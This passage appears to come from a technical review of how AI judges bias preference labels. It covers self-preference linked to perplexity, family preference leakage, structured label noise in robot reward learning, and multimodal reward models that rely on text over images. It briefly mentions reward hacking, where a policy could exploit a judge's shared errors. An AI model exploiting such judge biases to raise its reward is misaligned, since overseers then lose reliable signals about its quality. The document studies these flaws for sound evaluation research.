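A judge could favour its own text without recognising it, if it favours whatever it finds predictable. Perplexity measures how predictable a text is to a given model. The model assigns a probability to each token (a word or part of a word) given everything before it, and for a text of N tokens

perplexity = exp( −(1/N) × Σ log p(token | preceding text) )

Perplexity would be 2 if every token had a probability of one half, and 10 if every token had a probability of one tenth. A model's own text usually has low perplexity for that model, because the model generates text by choosing tokens to which it assigns a high probability.

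Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2024), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, tested this account on 33,000 dialogues from Chatbot Arena, in which people compared answers from two models. They measured self-preference as how often a judge agreed with people who chose its own answer, minus how often it agreed with people who chose the other model's answer. GPT-4 agreed 94.5% of the time in the first case and 42.5% in the second, which gave it a score of 0.52, the highest of the eight judges.

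This number has the same weakness as Saito and colleagues' verbosity measure. People chose GPT-4's answer in 88% of these pairs, so if they erred at random on only 7% of pairs, a judge that always picked the better answer would also score 0.52.

The perplexity test is more informative. For six open-weight judges, the researchers grouped pairs by the difference in perplexity between the two answers and compared the judge's choices with people's in each group. Four of the judges favoured the more predictable (lower-perplexity) answer more strongly than people did. The researchers then separated pairs that included the judge's own answer from pairs that did not. At the same difference in perplexity, these four judges chose an answer about equally often whether or not they had written it. This suggests that self-preference is a by-product of a preference for predictable text. The test could not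 include GPT-4 because its perplexities were unavailable.

Later results suggest that perplexity is only part of the explanation. *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026), which compares answers in English and Chinese, finds a correlation of only about −0.3 to −0.4 between a judge's preference and the difference in log perplexity. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) examines the quarter of outputs that each judge found most predictable, where self-preference should disappear if perplexity fully explained it. The self-preference ratio there, where 1 means no self-preference, was 1.48 for coding tasks and 1.03 for health questions. For code that judges identified as their own, it was 1.88. Recognition may therefore play a part, or the judges may use the same cues to identify code and to rate it.

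### When the judge's own answer is better

A strong model has good reason to choose its own answers more often than a weak model does, because more of them are correct. In *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) had 11 judges compare their own answers with those of the same seven models on maths, factual and coding questions, whose answers can be checked. Judges that answered more questions correctly also chose themselves more often. On maths pairs with exactly one correct answer, about 97% of Qwen2.5-72B's votes for itself were right, but when its own answer was wrong, it chose that answer 86% of the time. Both figures can be true because a strong model's answer is seldom the wrong one.

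The 86% is too high to come from guessing, but it may have nothing to do with authorship. A model that makes a mistake while solving a problem may repeat it while judging, and so accept the same wrong answer from anyone. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues, 2026) therefore compares a judge's support for its own inferior answer with its support for another model's inferior answer to the same question, and counts only the extra support for its own as self-preference. Over 37,448 comparisons, 10.4% of the self-preference measured by earlier methods remained.

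They also repeated the summary experiment, with GPT-5 judging which summary was better. When their own summary was the worse one, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 supported it 18 to 23 percentage points less than they supported other models' worse summaries. Some large models still showed extra support for their own answers, for example 20 points for Qwen2.5-72B in maths and 23 for Llama-3.3-70B on factual questions, but these figures rest on only 20 and 58 questions. The control may also remove too much, because if the substitute answer comes from a related model, subtracting the support for it removes any preference for the model family's style.

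The two studies found different results on whether reasoning at length before judging reduces self-preference. Chen and colleagues found that judges chose their own wrong answers less often when they did this. Roytburg and colleagues, who used the stricter control, found inconsistent effects, and Qwen models often favoured themselves more after reasoning.

Whether a judge favours its own mistakes or accepts the same mistakes from anyone matters less for training, because in both cases it labels a wrong answer as better. If the policy is the same model as the judge, or a similar one, the wrong labels will favour the mistakes that the policy tends to make.

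*Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) controlled for quality by comparing judges on the same answers, since open-ended questions have no answer key. The judges came from four open-weight families (Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Yi). Each judge saw answers from other families and from a different-sized model in its own family, but never its own. The Qwen and Yi judges favoured their own families equally, by 7.6 percentage points. The Qwen judge gave Qwen answers 62.0% of its support, compared with an average of 54.4% from the other three judges, and the Yi judge gave Yi answers 49.7%, compared with 42.1%. Qwen's share was higher because its answers were stronger, so looking only at each judge's support for its own family would wrongly suggest that Qwen was biased and Yi was fair. The Llama judge favoured its own family by 3.4 points and the Gemma judge by 8.4.

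Human verdicts on a subset of the pairs did not explain the judges' preference for text from their own model family, although the two annotators agreed on only two-thirds of those pairs. Predictability explained more of it. Text from a judge's own family had a perplexity of about 2 for that judge, compared with about 4 for other text, and adding this difference to the regression reduced the family effect by 61%. Awuni and colleagues do not claim that predictability causes the preference, because some common factor could make a text both easier to predict and more highly rated.

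### Changing only the author's name

If judges prefer their own text because they recognise it, telling them who wrote each text should change their verdicts. Panickssery and colleagues tested this by swapping the author labels on summaries from two datasets. In one dataset, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 switched their preference to the summary labelled as their own. The swap had no clear effect in the other dataset, or on Llama 2.

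Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, removed differences in wording by having ten models each choose 20 story elements from the same list of 200. The models then rated one another's selections. Without labels, the judges showed no overall self-preference after the researchers controlled for selection quality and each judge's severity, and excluded two judges that gave nearly everything the same scores. With labels, the average rating on a seven-point scale was about 4.9 for selections labelled "your own selection" and 4.5 for those labelled "another language model", regardless of which model had made them. All ten judges showed this difference.

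Model names in a filename have a less consistent effect. In *Same Text, Different Filename* (November 2026), Popov gave six filenames to each of four texts he had written himself. One filename was neutral, two contained human names, and three attributed the text to ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini. Three judges each scored every combination 152 times on a scale from 0 to 10, which gave 10,944 scores. In a second study, the same judges scored 90 texts by models from their three families. The table shows differences in points.

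| Judge | Own family's name against rivals' names, human texts | Range over the four texts | Own family's writing, neutral filename | Own family's name against rivals' names, own family's writing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | −0.04 | −0.14 to +0.03 | +0.34 | +0.02 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | −0.10 | −0.56 to +0.75 | −0.28 | +0.02 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | +0.05 | +0.03 to +0.07 | +0.55 | +0.16 |

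On the human texts, only Gemini favoured its own family's name on average. Claude's average effect was small because large effects in opposite directions offset each other. The many repetitions make the results precise for these four texts, but four texts by one author are weak evidence about other texts. Popov also had to put the filename in the prompt, because the service used for the tests strips the names of uploaded files. The label effect was different in a small check with uploaded files.

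The fourth column adjusts for how harshly each judge scores and how well each author model writes in general. For all three judges, whether their own model family wrote the text affected scores more than whether the family's name appeared with it, although Claude scored its own family's writing lower. One possible reason this differs from Chae and colleagues' result is that "your own" tells the judge its relationship to the text, while "Claude" in a filename matters only if the judge connects the name with itself. A product name may also affect scores through the product's reputation.

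### Preference leakage

A model can pass its style to other models trained on its text. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested whether a judge favours models trained on data from a model related to the judge. They had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 answer the same 30,000 prompts, and trained a separate copy of a smaller student model to imitate each set of answers. The same three models then judged the students against each other.

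Suppose a student's win rate is a with the judge related to its training data and b with the other judge. The leakage score is equivalent to (a − b)/(a + b), averaged over the two students. If the related judge gives a student 62% and the other judge gives it 38%, the score is 24%. For students based on Mistral-7B, with data from GPT-4o and Gemini, the scores were:

| Relation between the judge and the data generator | Leakage score |
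|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% |
| Generator trained on the judge's outputs | 19.3% to 22.3% |
| Same family, same series | 8.9% |
| Same family, different series | 2.8% |

The last figure may be low partly because the judges were older, weaker models, whose noisier verdicts would hide a preference. Leakage is not universal, since the scores for GPT-4o paired with Llama 3.3 were close to zero. Leakage in the GPT-4o and Gemini pair grew with the share of generated text in the training data, with no threshold below which it vanished.

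The judges could not identify their students' answers much better than chance, but a small classifier trained to tell the three students apart was right 82.4% of the time. The answers therefore contain traces of their source, which may influence a judge even when it cannot identify the source. When another model rewrote the answers to remove their style, the score for GPT-4o and Gemini fell from 17.5% to 9.0%. Part of the fall may have occurred because the rewriting model added its own style to every answer.

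These scores measure contaminated evaluation, which inflates a student's win rate without necessarily making the student worse. Contaminated training labels are a separate problem, which Li and colleagues studied by training the student on human-written examples and then using DPO with verdicts from GPT-4o or Gemini on pairs of responses. The leakage score was 5.2%, so learning from a model's choices passed on much less of its preferences than imitating its answers did. This was only one setup, and a score from the same judges cannot show whether the labels made the student worse.

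How much this preference distorts labels depends on the source of the answers. When a dataset pools answers from several models, the model family that produced an answer can be treated like any other feature in the formula for directional bias. In the experiment by Awuni and colleagues, judges gave their own family an average of 55.1% of their support, compared with 50% for unbiased judges. That corresponds to a reward advantage of about 0.2. If a reward model learned this advantage exactly, training at β = 0.1 would multiply the relative odds of text in that family's style by more than seven.

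When the policy wrote both answers, authorship cancels out, but predictability does not. Suppose the judge is the reference model itself and adds b × log reference(output) to the reward. The formula for the best policy then becomes

policy(output) ∝ reference(output)^(1 + b/β) × exp(r(output) / β)

When b equals β, an answer that was ten times as likely as another of equal quality becomes a hundred times as likely. The policy would grow more repetitive even if the judge made no other error, and the effect could compound if the policy labelled its own answers in repeated rounds. This prediction follows from the formula, and none of these experiments measured it.

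### Why a panel of related judges keeps the bias

Developers often average several judges' verdicts. Averaging reduces errors that differ from judge to judge, but leaves any error that they share. Suppose each judge adds b to the reward of answers from its own family. A panel of three judges from one family still adds b on average to that family's answers, while a panel of four with only one judge from that family adds b/4. The bias cancels only if the competing families have equally many judges and equally strong preferences.

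*Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) points out that an error shared by the judges on a panel moves the average without causing disagreement, so agreement among them does not rule out such an error. Mixing model families helps only partly. In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026), groups of three different models reduced average bias by 37.0% in sentiment ratings and 34.6% in toxicity ratings, but judges from different families still share many of their errors.

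The choice of judges on a panel can change which candidate wins. Awuni and colleagues found that panels with one judge related to one of the candidates gave a different outcome from a balanced panel in 18.5% of comparisons. Family preference doesn't explain all of these differences, since removing one family from the balanced panel also changed between 2.2% and 13.4% of outcomes.

A developer who balances a panel of judges by model family can also miss relationships that come from training data. A GPT-4o judge may favour a Mistral model trained on GPT-4o's answers, even though the two models belong to different families. Most developers do not disclose which models generated their training data.

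## Vision-language models comparing images of control and robot tasks

When the policy controls a robot or a simulated body, the judge compares images instead of texts. Most of this work uses simulators, which record the position of every object. A program can therefore calculate which of two images shows more progress towards the goal and count the judge's mistakes without human labels.

### From image comparisons to a reward

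*RL-VLM-F* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2024) trains a policy using only a one-line description of the goal and images of the scene. The paper tests the method on seven simulated tasks. In CartPole, the policy balances a pole on a moving cart. In three tasks from the MetaWorld collection, a robot arm opens a drawer, pushes a ball into a goal (Soccer) or sweeps a cube into a hole (Sweep Into). The other three tasks are folding a cloth, straightening a rope and moving a glass of water without spilling it.

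The policy and the reward model both start out random. As the policy acts, the program stores an image of each step, then draws pairs of images at random and sends them to the judge. The judge was Gemini Pro for every task except cloth folding, where GPT-4V did better. It first describes each image and any difference between them that matters for the goal. It then receives a second prompt with this description but without the images, and answers 0 if the first image is closer to the goal, 1 if the second is, and −1 if the description is inconclusive or lists no difference.

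The program discards pairs labelled −1 and fits a Bradley–Terry reward model to the rest. It then recalculates the rewards of all stored steps, trains the policy on them and repeats the cycle. For the MetaWorld tasks, the judge compares 40 pairs in each cycle, up to 20,000 in total. The policy receives the state of the scene as numbers rather than images.

Because the program draws both images at random, a position bias cannot consistently favour the better one. The judge cannot look at the images again when it answers the second prompt, so it cannot recover a detail that the description left out. Even so, on three of the four tasks where Wang and colleagues compared the two methods, asking for a description first gave better policies than asking directly for a verdict. By contrast, written reasoning lowered GPT-4's accuracy in the tests by Zeng and colleagues on misleading text answers.

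On six of the seven tasks, policies trained on the judge's labels did at least as well as policies trained on labels calculated from the simulator's own reward. On Sweep Into they did better. Wang and colleagues suspect that this is because the simulator's reward gives credit for grasping the cube, which the robot doesn't need to do to push it into the hole. If they are right, the supposedly perfect labels were biased towards grasping. The judge's prompt mentioned only the distance between the cube and the hole, so its labels didn't have this bias.

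In the MetaWorld images, the researchers made the robot arm transparent and moved the camera to put the object near the centre, so that the judge would focus on the object. An arm reaching towards a closed drawer might look like progress, so the judge could easily base its preference on the arm's position rather than on whether the drawer had moved. Hiding the arm keeps any such bias out of the labels, but it also means the experiment can't show whether the judge would have had it.

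### Errors become rarer as the difference in progress grows

Wang and colleagues sorted the image pairs into ten groups by the difference in true progress and checked the judge's labels in each. As the difference grew, the judge generally gave more correct labels, fewer wrong ones and fewer answers of −1. The trend was clearest for CartPole, Soccer and the drawer task. The judge was right more often than wrong on every task.

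This is direct evidence that errors depend on difficulty, but it does not rule out a directional bias. Suppose a judge adds 0.8 to the reward of whichever image has more of some irrelevant feature, and that image is the better one in half of the pairs. The judge errs on 39% of pairs when the true rewards differ by 0.5 and on 6% when they differ by 3. An unbiased judge that follows the Bradley–Terry model would err on 38% and 5%. These error rates are almost the same, so a plot of errors against progress would hardly reveal the bias.

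Splitting each group by which image has more of the feature would reveal it, as with the matched sets of text pairs described earlier.

### Placing errors on chosen pairs

In their study of feature-dependent noise, Li and colleagues control where label errors occur to find out how their location affects training. They start with labels that a script calculates from the true reward, then reverse some of them. The noise function N(A, B) is the chance of reversing the label for A and B, two recordings of short stretches of movement. The noisy teacher's preferences follow the earlier formula for random label noise, with N(A, B) in place of the constant flip rate e.

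The assumption that order does not matter, N(A, B) = N(B, A), excludes position bias but still allows a bias towards a feature of the recordings. N could be high whenever the worse recording has more of that feature, because swapping the two recordings does not change which one has more.

They test several ways of choosing which labels to reverse:

- Similarity noise affects recordings that resemble each other. One version sets N to 1 divided by the squared distance between the recordings, up to a maximum of 1. Another measures the distance after a neural network has compressed the recordings.
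- Magnitude noise affects pairs that differ greatly in some physical quantity, such as the torque at the joints.
- Margin noise affects pairs to which the reward model currently assigns nearly equal rewards. N is 1 below a chosen threshold and 0 above it.
- Hybrid noise combines margin noise with similarity or magnitude noise.
- Adversarial noise reverses the labels whose wrong version the reward model would find most plausible.

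The formula for magnitude noise breaks the assumption of symmetry. If Δ is the average torque in A minus the average torque in B, then

N(A, B) = σ( β × sign(Δ) × log(1 + |Δ|) )

with β set to 1. If Δ is 3, the chance of reversing the label is 80%. Swapping the recordings changes Δ to −3 and the chance to 20%. In general, a swap turns N into 1 − N, so if the order were random, the average chance would be 50% for every pair and the labels would contain no information about which recording was better. The experiments use overall error rates between 10% and 40%, so they can't have applied this formula directly to randomly ordered pairs. The written description of the results says only that magnitude noise reverses labels on pairs with large differences.

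None of these types is a directional bias. Magnitude noise, for example, reverses a label regardless of whether the recording with more torque was better. Any overall tendency for the labels to favour low or high torque would depend on how torque correlates with reward in the task.

Margin noise is also harsher than the errors of a teacher who guesses on hard pairs. Such a teacher gets about half of those pairs right, so it would have to guess on 60% of all pairs to get 30% of the labels wrong. Menon and colleagues showed that noise leaves the best classifier unchanged if every error rate is below one half, but their result does not apply here because margin noise reverses every label below the threshold. The affected pairs need not be hard to judge, because a poorly trained reward model can assign nearly equal rewards to recordings that differ greatly in quality.

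### Filtering out implausible labels

Li and colleagues trained their policies with RIME, a 2024 method designed for random label noise. RIME compares each label with the reward model's prediction, keeps labels that agree well enough, and reverses those it classifies as errors. It measures disagreement by KL divergence, which for a hard label equals the negative logarithm of the probability the reward model assigned to that label.

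Filtering out labels that disagree strongly with the reward model works well when the model is mostly right and fairly confident. If it gives the better recording a probability of 0.9, the correct label has a disagreement of 0.1 and the wrong label 2.3, so a threshold can separate them. If it gives the better recording a probability of only 0.55, the disagreements are 0.6 and 0.8. Errors on pairs like these are hard to filter out, and all the errors from margin noise fall on such pairs.

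The researchers tested RIME on three simulated bodies: a two-legged Walker, a running HalfCheetah and a four-legged Quadruped. The table gives the return, the total true reward in an episode, averaged over five training runs. Higher is better.

| Labels reversed | HalfCheetah, 30% | HalfCheetah, 40% | Walker, 30% | Walker, 40% | Quadruped, 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 473 | 309 | 363 | 120 | 313 |
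| On similar recordings | 381 | 270 | 517 | 360 | 214 |
| On large differences in torque | 440 | 114 | 625 | 271 | 216 |
| Where the reward model is uncertain | 182 | 2 | 498 | 113 | 195 |
| On similar recordings where it is uncertain | 295 | 0 | 369 | 170 | 156 |

The drop from 473 to 182 on HalfCheetah is unlikely to be due to chance, since the standard deviations are 83 and 114. But on Walker, structured errors did less harm than random ones. With 40% of labels wrong, the return was 360 when the errors fell on similar recordings and 120 when they fell at random. Li and colleagues suggest that similar recordings usually earn similar rewards, so wrong labels on them distort the reward model less. This does not explain why the same noise lowered the return on HalfCheetah and Quadruped.

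Across the three bodies, structured noise gave a lower average return than random noise in 65 of 96 comparisons. The count was 20 of 24 at an error rate of 10%, 11 at 20%, 18 at 30% and 16 at 40%. Hybrid noise gave the lowest return in 10 of the 12 combinations of body and error rate. However, for the hybrid with magnitude noise, the researchers tried several weightings and chose one separately for each combination, which made them more likely to find a damaging one.

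Results vary even more on a MetaWorld task in which the robot presses a button. With 40% of labels wrong, the return was 1,238 when the errors were random, 68 when they fell on pairs the reward model was uncertain about, and 2,907 when they fell on pairs that differed greatly in the movement of the robot's hand. The error rate alone is therefore a poor predictor of how well a policy will learn.

Li and colleagues also compared RIME with PEBBLE, SURF and RUNE, three methods that do not try to filter out errors. They report that RIME was not consistently the best in 94% of cases on HalfCheetah, 63% on Walker and 56% on Quadruped. These figures sound worse for RIME than they are, because four equally good methods would each fail to be the best 75% of the time. The average final returns in their tables are also more favourable to RIME. It had the highest average in 6 of 32 combinations of noise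 type and error rate on HalfCheetah and in 23 of 32 on Quadruped, while four equally good methods would each be expected to have the highest in 8.

The filter's weakness is clearest on HalfCheetah with 30% of labels wrong. When the errors were random, RIME, PEBBLE and RUNE all had returns between 455 and 475. When the errors fell where the reward model was uncertain, RIME reached only 182, compared with 322 for PEBBLE and 413 for RUNE. The comparison isn't exact, because each method's own reward model determined which labels to reverse. SURF did poorly in both cases. It adds labels based on its own reward model, which may multiply errors the model has already learned.

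A directional bias could also defeat RIME if the reward model learns it. Once the reward model has learned the judge's preference for a surface feature, the biased labels agree with its predictions and the correct ones look implausible. RIME would then keep the errors and might reverse correct labels. This follows from how the filter works, but the experiments with reversed labels did not test it.

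Another remedy is to give less weight to pairs on which the teacher is likely to err. Li and colleagues tried this in addition to RIME and describe it as effective. The developer has to know what kind of noise the teacher produces. The developer could use a measure of similarity if the errors occur on similar recordings, but would first have to identify the relevant feature if the teacher has a directional bias.

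### Replacing the script with a vision-language model

Li and colleagues then used real judges, three sizes of the open-weight vision-language model family Qwen2.5-VL, to compare images from CartPole and Soccer. They used a two-step prompt like the one in *RL-VLM-F*. For each judge, they also trained a policy on labels with the same share of errors as the judge's, but placed at random. CartPole returns are negative, so values closer to zero are better.

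| Task | Judge | Wrong labels | Return with the judge's labels | Return with random errors at the same rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 7B | 45.8% | −201.42 | −2,237.46 |
| CartPole | 32B | 7.0% | −158.31 | −21.70 |
| CartPole | 72B | 0.8% | −45.96 | −23.07 |
| Soccer | 7B | 46.3% | 5.20 | 66.73 |
| Soccer | 32B | 35.6% | 301.18 | 361.54 |
| Soccer | 72B | 29.6% | 84.75 | 3.33 |

In the first row, nearly half of the small judge's labels were wrong, yet the policy learned to balance the pole fairly well, whereas random errors at the same rate ruined training. Li and colleagues explain that most of the wrong labels were on similar images. A judge that guessed on about 92% of pairs and was always right on the other 8% would have nearly the same error rate as the small judge. If that 8% included the pairs with one upright and one fallen pole, the reward model would get reliable labels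 on the comparisons that matter most. With random errors, labels on those pairs would be right only 54% of the time.

The next two rows do not fit this explanation. If the larger judges' errors also fell on similar images, their policies should have done at least as well as those trained with random errors, but both did worse. The researchers trained only one policy for each larger judge, and returns can vary widely between runs. At an error rate of 0.8%, almost all the labels are correct whether the errors are random or the judge's, so the difference between −46 and −23 probably has little to do with errors. The difference at 7% is larger, but whether it is due to chance can't be judged from a single run.

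Li and colleagues also say that the policy learned CartPole faster with the 7B judge than with the larger ones, and that noisier teachers can sometimes be more effective. But the policy trained with the 7B judge had the lowest final return of the three, and the comparison again relies on only one run for each larger judge.

No policy solved Soccer, whether its training labels contained the judge's errors or random ones. The judge's labels led to a lower return than labels with random errors at two of the three sizes, although the researchers say the judge's errors often fell on similar images in this task too. Wang and colleagues had already shown that the method can work on Soccer, by training a policy on Gemini Pro's labels that did as well as one trained on labels from the true reward. The Soccer results for Qwen therefore don't show that errors on similar images are harmless in general.

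### Similar images or misleading ones

Li and colleagues say that language models often favour features that are easy to see over those that matter for the task, which would be a directional bias. Their evidence is that the models often err when the images are similar, which they illustrate with examples but do not measure. This evidence instead supports errors that depend on how difficult the comparison is. In their CartPole example, one pole leans left and the other right at almost the same angle, and the judge picks the wrong one, but nothing suggests that it prefers poles that lean one way.

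In their Soccer example, the ball is already in the goal in one image, but the judge describes it as out of view and prefers the other image. The images show very different amounts of progress, so similarity can't explain the error. If the goal often hides the ball after a successful shot, and the judge then rates that image lower, the errors will all push the policy away from scoring. The ball's visibility would then act as a surface feature. One example can't show how often this happens, but this error is more likely to reflect directional bias than the errors on similar images.

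A simulator makes it possible to test for both. For Soccer, a researcher could choose two positions of the ball, one nearer the goal, and render each with the robot arm beside the ball and with the arm far away. The goal in the prompt is to move the ball into the goal, so only the position of the ball should count. The judge would then compare two kinds of pair in both orders:

- The nearer ball has the arm beside it, and the farther ball does not.
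- The farther ball has the arm beside it, and the nearer ball does not.

As with text, a judge biased towards images with the arm beside the ball would be less accurate on the second kind. Errors that depend only on difficulty would lower accuracy equally on both kinds. To make counterfactual pairs, the researcher could move only the arm and leave the ball in place. A judge without this bias should then answer −1 or choose each image equally often.

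The researcher should count answers of −1 separately. If the judge answers −1 mainly when the nearer ball is the one without the arm, discarding those pairs would leave mostly pairs in which the nearer ball is the one with the arm. Even if every remaining label were correct, the reward model would have little evidence that the ball matters and the arm does not.

To test whether the hidden ball explains the judge's errors, the researcher could make the goal frame transparent, as Wang and colleagues did with the robot arm, and see whether the judge starts to recognise successful shots. A final experiment would compare two policies to measure the effect on training. One would learn from labels with errors on pairs of similar images, and the other from labels with the same number of errors on pairs where the worse image has the misleading feature. Any difference in return would come from the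 kind of error rather than the number.

### Rating one recording at a time

Luu, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Rating-Based Reinforcement Learning to Effectively Leverage Feedback from Large Vision-Language Models*, propose ERL-VLM, in which the judge rates each recording separately and so never has to choose between two similar ones. They argue that when a judge compares two recordings that are equally good or bad, it often reports a difference anyway. Discarding pairs labelled −1 avoids some of these errors but wastes the queries. Their judge, Gemini 1.5 Pro, uses a short rating scale such as "bad", "average" and "good".

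Wang and colleagues also tried asking for a score between 0 and 1, and found that comparisons gave better policies on every task. For the drawer, the judge gave most images a score of 0, and the reward model apparently learned to predict 0 for everything. Luu and colleagues describe the same problem with ratings. Almost every recording early in training is bad, so the reward model learns to predict a bad rating for everything. They correct for this by including examples of every rating in each training batch and giving the rarer ratings more weight.

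They also change the loss to reduce the effect of wrong ratings. The usual loss is −log P, where P is the probability the reward model assigns to the judge's rating. They replace it with the mean absolute error, which for a single rating equals 2 × (1 − P). Under the usual loss, a rating with P = 0.01 contributes 4.6, nearly seven times as much as one with P = 0.5. Under the new loss, it contributes about twice as much. An isolated error that conflicts with the rest of the data therefore has less influence.

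With these changes, ERL-VLM outperformed the other methods on six of seven groups of tasks, which included MetaWorld and simulated household jobs such as cooling or cleaning an object. It performed about as well as *RL-VLM-F* on opening a drawer. On a real robot, it opened a drawer in 60% of attempts, compared with 37% for a policy that received rewards only occasionally and 23% for one that imitated human demonstrations.

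Avoiding ambiguous pairs explains only part of ERL-VLM's advantage over *RL-VLM-F*. On the household tasks, *RL-VLM-F* had only about 75 comparisons per task, which Luu and colleagues consider too few because each comparison conveys little information. ERL-VLM also used a different loss and a different way of sampling the data. When Luu and colleagues removed its improvements separately on the MetaWorld tasks, the new loss made the largest difference. Wrong labels therefore seem to matter at least as much as wasted or ambiguous queries.

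A judge that rates recordings no longer has to separate two similar ones, but some ambiguity remains because it still has to place borderline recordings on one side of a boundary. Policies did worse on both tasks tested with four rating levels than with two or three, probably because the judge became less consistent. Two levels worked best for Sweep Into, where the object is either in the hole or not, and three worked best for the drawer task, where the drawer can be partly open.

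Switching to ratings would not remove a directional bias, because a judge that favors recordings with the arm near the object can give all of them higher ratings. The new loss could even strengthen such a bias, because its average over many ratings is lowest when the reward model puts all its probability on the most frequent rating. If the judge rated some kind of failure "good" 57% of the time and "bad" otherwise, a reward model flexible enough to fully minimize either loss would give "good" a probability of 100% under the new loss and 57% under the usual one.

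## Multimodal judges that rely on the text instead of the image

When a vision-language model answers questions about an image, its judge receives the image, the question and the written answers. The judge can therefore choose an answer for its wording without checking it against the image, unlike the judges in the control tasks, which had only images to compare.

### Removing the image

Li, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *The Devil Is in the Details*, tested how much multimodal reward models, which score written answers to questions about an image, depend on the image. They trained reward models based on InternVL2-8B, an open-weight vision-language model, on three preference datasets. In VLFeedback, GPT-4V labelled the answers. In POVID, the losing answers are correct answers with false details added. In RLHF-V, the winning answers are a model's answers after people corrected the errors.

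The researchers removed the image during training, testing or both. The table gives accuracy on unseen pairs from the dataset used for training.

| Training | Testing | VLFeedback | POVID | RLHF-V |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With images | With images | 87.1% | 100.0% | 87.0% |
| With images | Without images | 82.5% | 98.8% | 84.3% |
| Without images | With images | 86.2% | 99.8% | 84.0% |
| Without images | Without images | 85.4% | 99.5% | 85.5% |

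A reward model that never received an image lost only 1.2 percentage points of accuracy on average. Accuracy barely falls because the way each dataset was built leaves patterns in the text that predict the label, and the test pairs contain the same patterns. In POVID, the false details are often descriptions that the question did not ask for, so a reward model can learn to penalise irrelevant description without checking whether it is true. Length is another cue, since the winner is the longer answer in 31.5% of POVID pairs and 67.8% of RLHF-V pairs. But balancing the test pairs for length reduced text-only accuracy only slightly, so length is not the main cue.

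An answer that ignores the question is worse whatever the image contains, so high accuracy without the image does not prove that anything is wrong. But a reward model that had learned to recognise good answers should also do well on the other datasets, and most of these models did not.

| Trained on | Tested on VLFeedback | Tested on POVID | Tested on RLHF-V |
|---|---|---|---|
| VLFeedback | 87.1% | 89.5% | 69.0% |
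| POVID | 60.0% | 100.0% | 47.8% |
| RLHF-V | 67.5% | 75.0% | 87.0% |

The models averaged 91.4% accuracy on the dataset they were trained on and 68.1% on the others. The model trained on POVID had a perfect score on POVID but scored at chance level on RLHF-V. Cutting VLFeedback from 79,000 training prompts to 3,000 only lowered average accuracy on the other two datasets from 79.3% to 78.8%.

The datasets may also differ in what counts as a better answer, which would lower these scores even for a model that used the image well. To connect the drop to text shortcuts, Li and colleagues split each new dataset into the pairs that the text-only reward model got right and those it got wrong. The ordinary reward model was on average 39.5 points less accurate on the pairs that the text-only model got wrong. Some of this gap has other causes, because those pairs will also include more that are mislabelled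 or hard for any model.

### Giving more weight to pairs that need the image

If some training pairs cannot be solved from the text, giving them more weight should make the reward model use the image. Li and colleagues do this in four steps:

1. They start two copies of the reward model from the same parameters. One copy receives the image and the other does not.
2. For each training pair, they calculate the usual Bradley–Terry loss for both copies. Call these L (with the image) and Lₜ (text only).
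3. They calculate the weight Lₜ / (L + Lₜ), which is high when the text-only copy does much worse than the copy with the image.
4. They multiply L by this weight and update the copy with the image. The text-only copy trains on its ordinary loss, and they discard it at the end.

Suppose the copy with the image gives the correct label a probability of 0.8, so L is 0.22. If the text-only copy gives it 0.95, the weight is 0.19. If the text-only copy gives it only 0.2, the weight is 0.88, nearly five times as large. A mislabelled pair that both copies get equally wrong has a weight of one half, so the method does not single out labelling errors for extra weight.

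Reweighting raised average accuracy on new datasets from 68.1% to 78.5% and lowered accuracy on the training dataset from 91.4% to 90.2%. Models with 2 and 4 billion parameters gained less on new datasets, at 6.4 and 6.8 points. Since the labels stayed the same, differences between the datasets' standards cannot explain the part of the original drop that reweighting recovered.

The researchers also used each reward model to select the best of 64 answers from InternVL2-8B, and GPT-4o scored the selected answers. On MM-Vet, a general test of visual skills, the ordinary reward model trained on RLHF-V selected answers that scored 39.9, below the 43.4 without selection. The reweighted version reached 44.5, and reweighting improved the score for every combination of three training datasets and three benchmarks. However, GPT-4o can also favour text over images, which may have affected these scores.

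### Informative answers that contradict the image

*When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (Zou, Sridhar and colleagues, 2026) studied prompted judges that choose between two answers. Removing the image lowered GPT-4o's agreement with people from 66.5% to 65.5% on one benchmark and from 61.1% to 57.9% on another. Across six judges, the image added at most about four points of agreement, and two judges did slightly better without it on the first benchmark.

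The researchers attribute this to a preference for informative answers, which add explanations, facts or context to a minimal reply. In one example, the judge compared two answers to a question about the name of a park. One answer correctly said that the image does not show the name, while the other gave a name and claimed that it was inscribed on a bench. The judge chose the second answer, although when asked the question directly, the same model answered that the name could not be determined.

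The preference for informative answers was measured by having GPT-4o decide which answer in each pair was more informative, without seeing the image or considering correctness. As a judge, GPT-4o agreed with people 85.3% of the time when they had preferred the more informative answer, but only 26.3% of the time when they had preferred the less informative one. Agreement this far below 50% is a sign of bias toward the more informative answer.

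Human mistakes could inflate the gap, as they could for the verbosity measure. People preferred the more informative answer in 68% of pairs. If 15% of their choices were random mistakes, a perfect judge would agree with them only about 65% of the time when they chose the less informative answer. That is still far above the measured 26.3%, and Zou and colleagues had corrected labelling errors by hand before the test. GPT-4o's gap might also be too large because GPT-4o decided which answers were informative, but other judges had similar gaps, including 52.9 points for a Llama model with 90 billion parameters.

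Longer answers are usually more informative, but length explains only part of the effect. Among pairs of nearly equal length, GPT-4o's gap was still 44.6 points, down from 59.0.

In most pairs the more informative answer was also the better one, so a judge could do well from the text alone. The small benefit from the image therefore does not mean that the judges ignored it. The image helped more on pairs where the less informative answer was better. When the researchers balanced the two kinds of pair, the judges' accuracy fell to around 55%.

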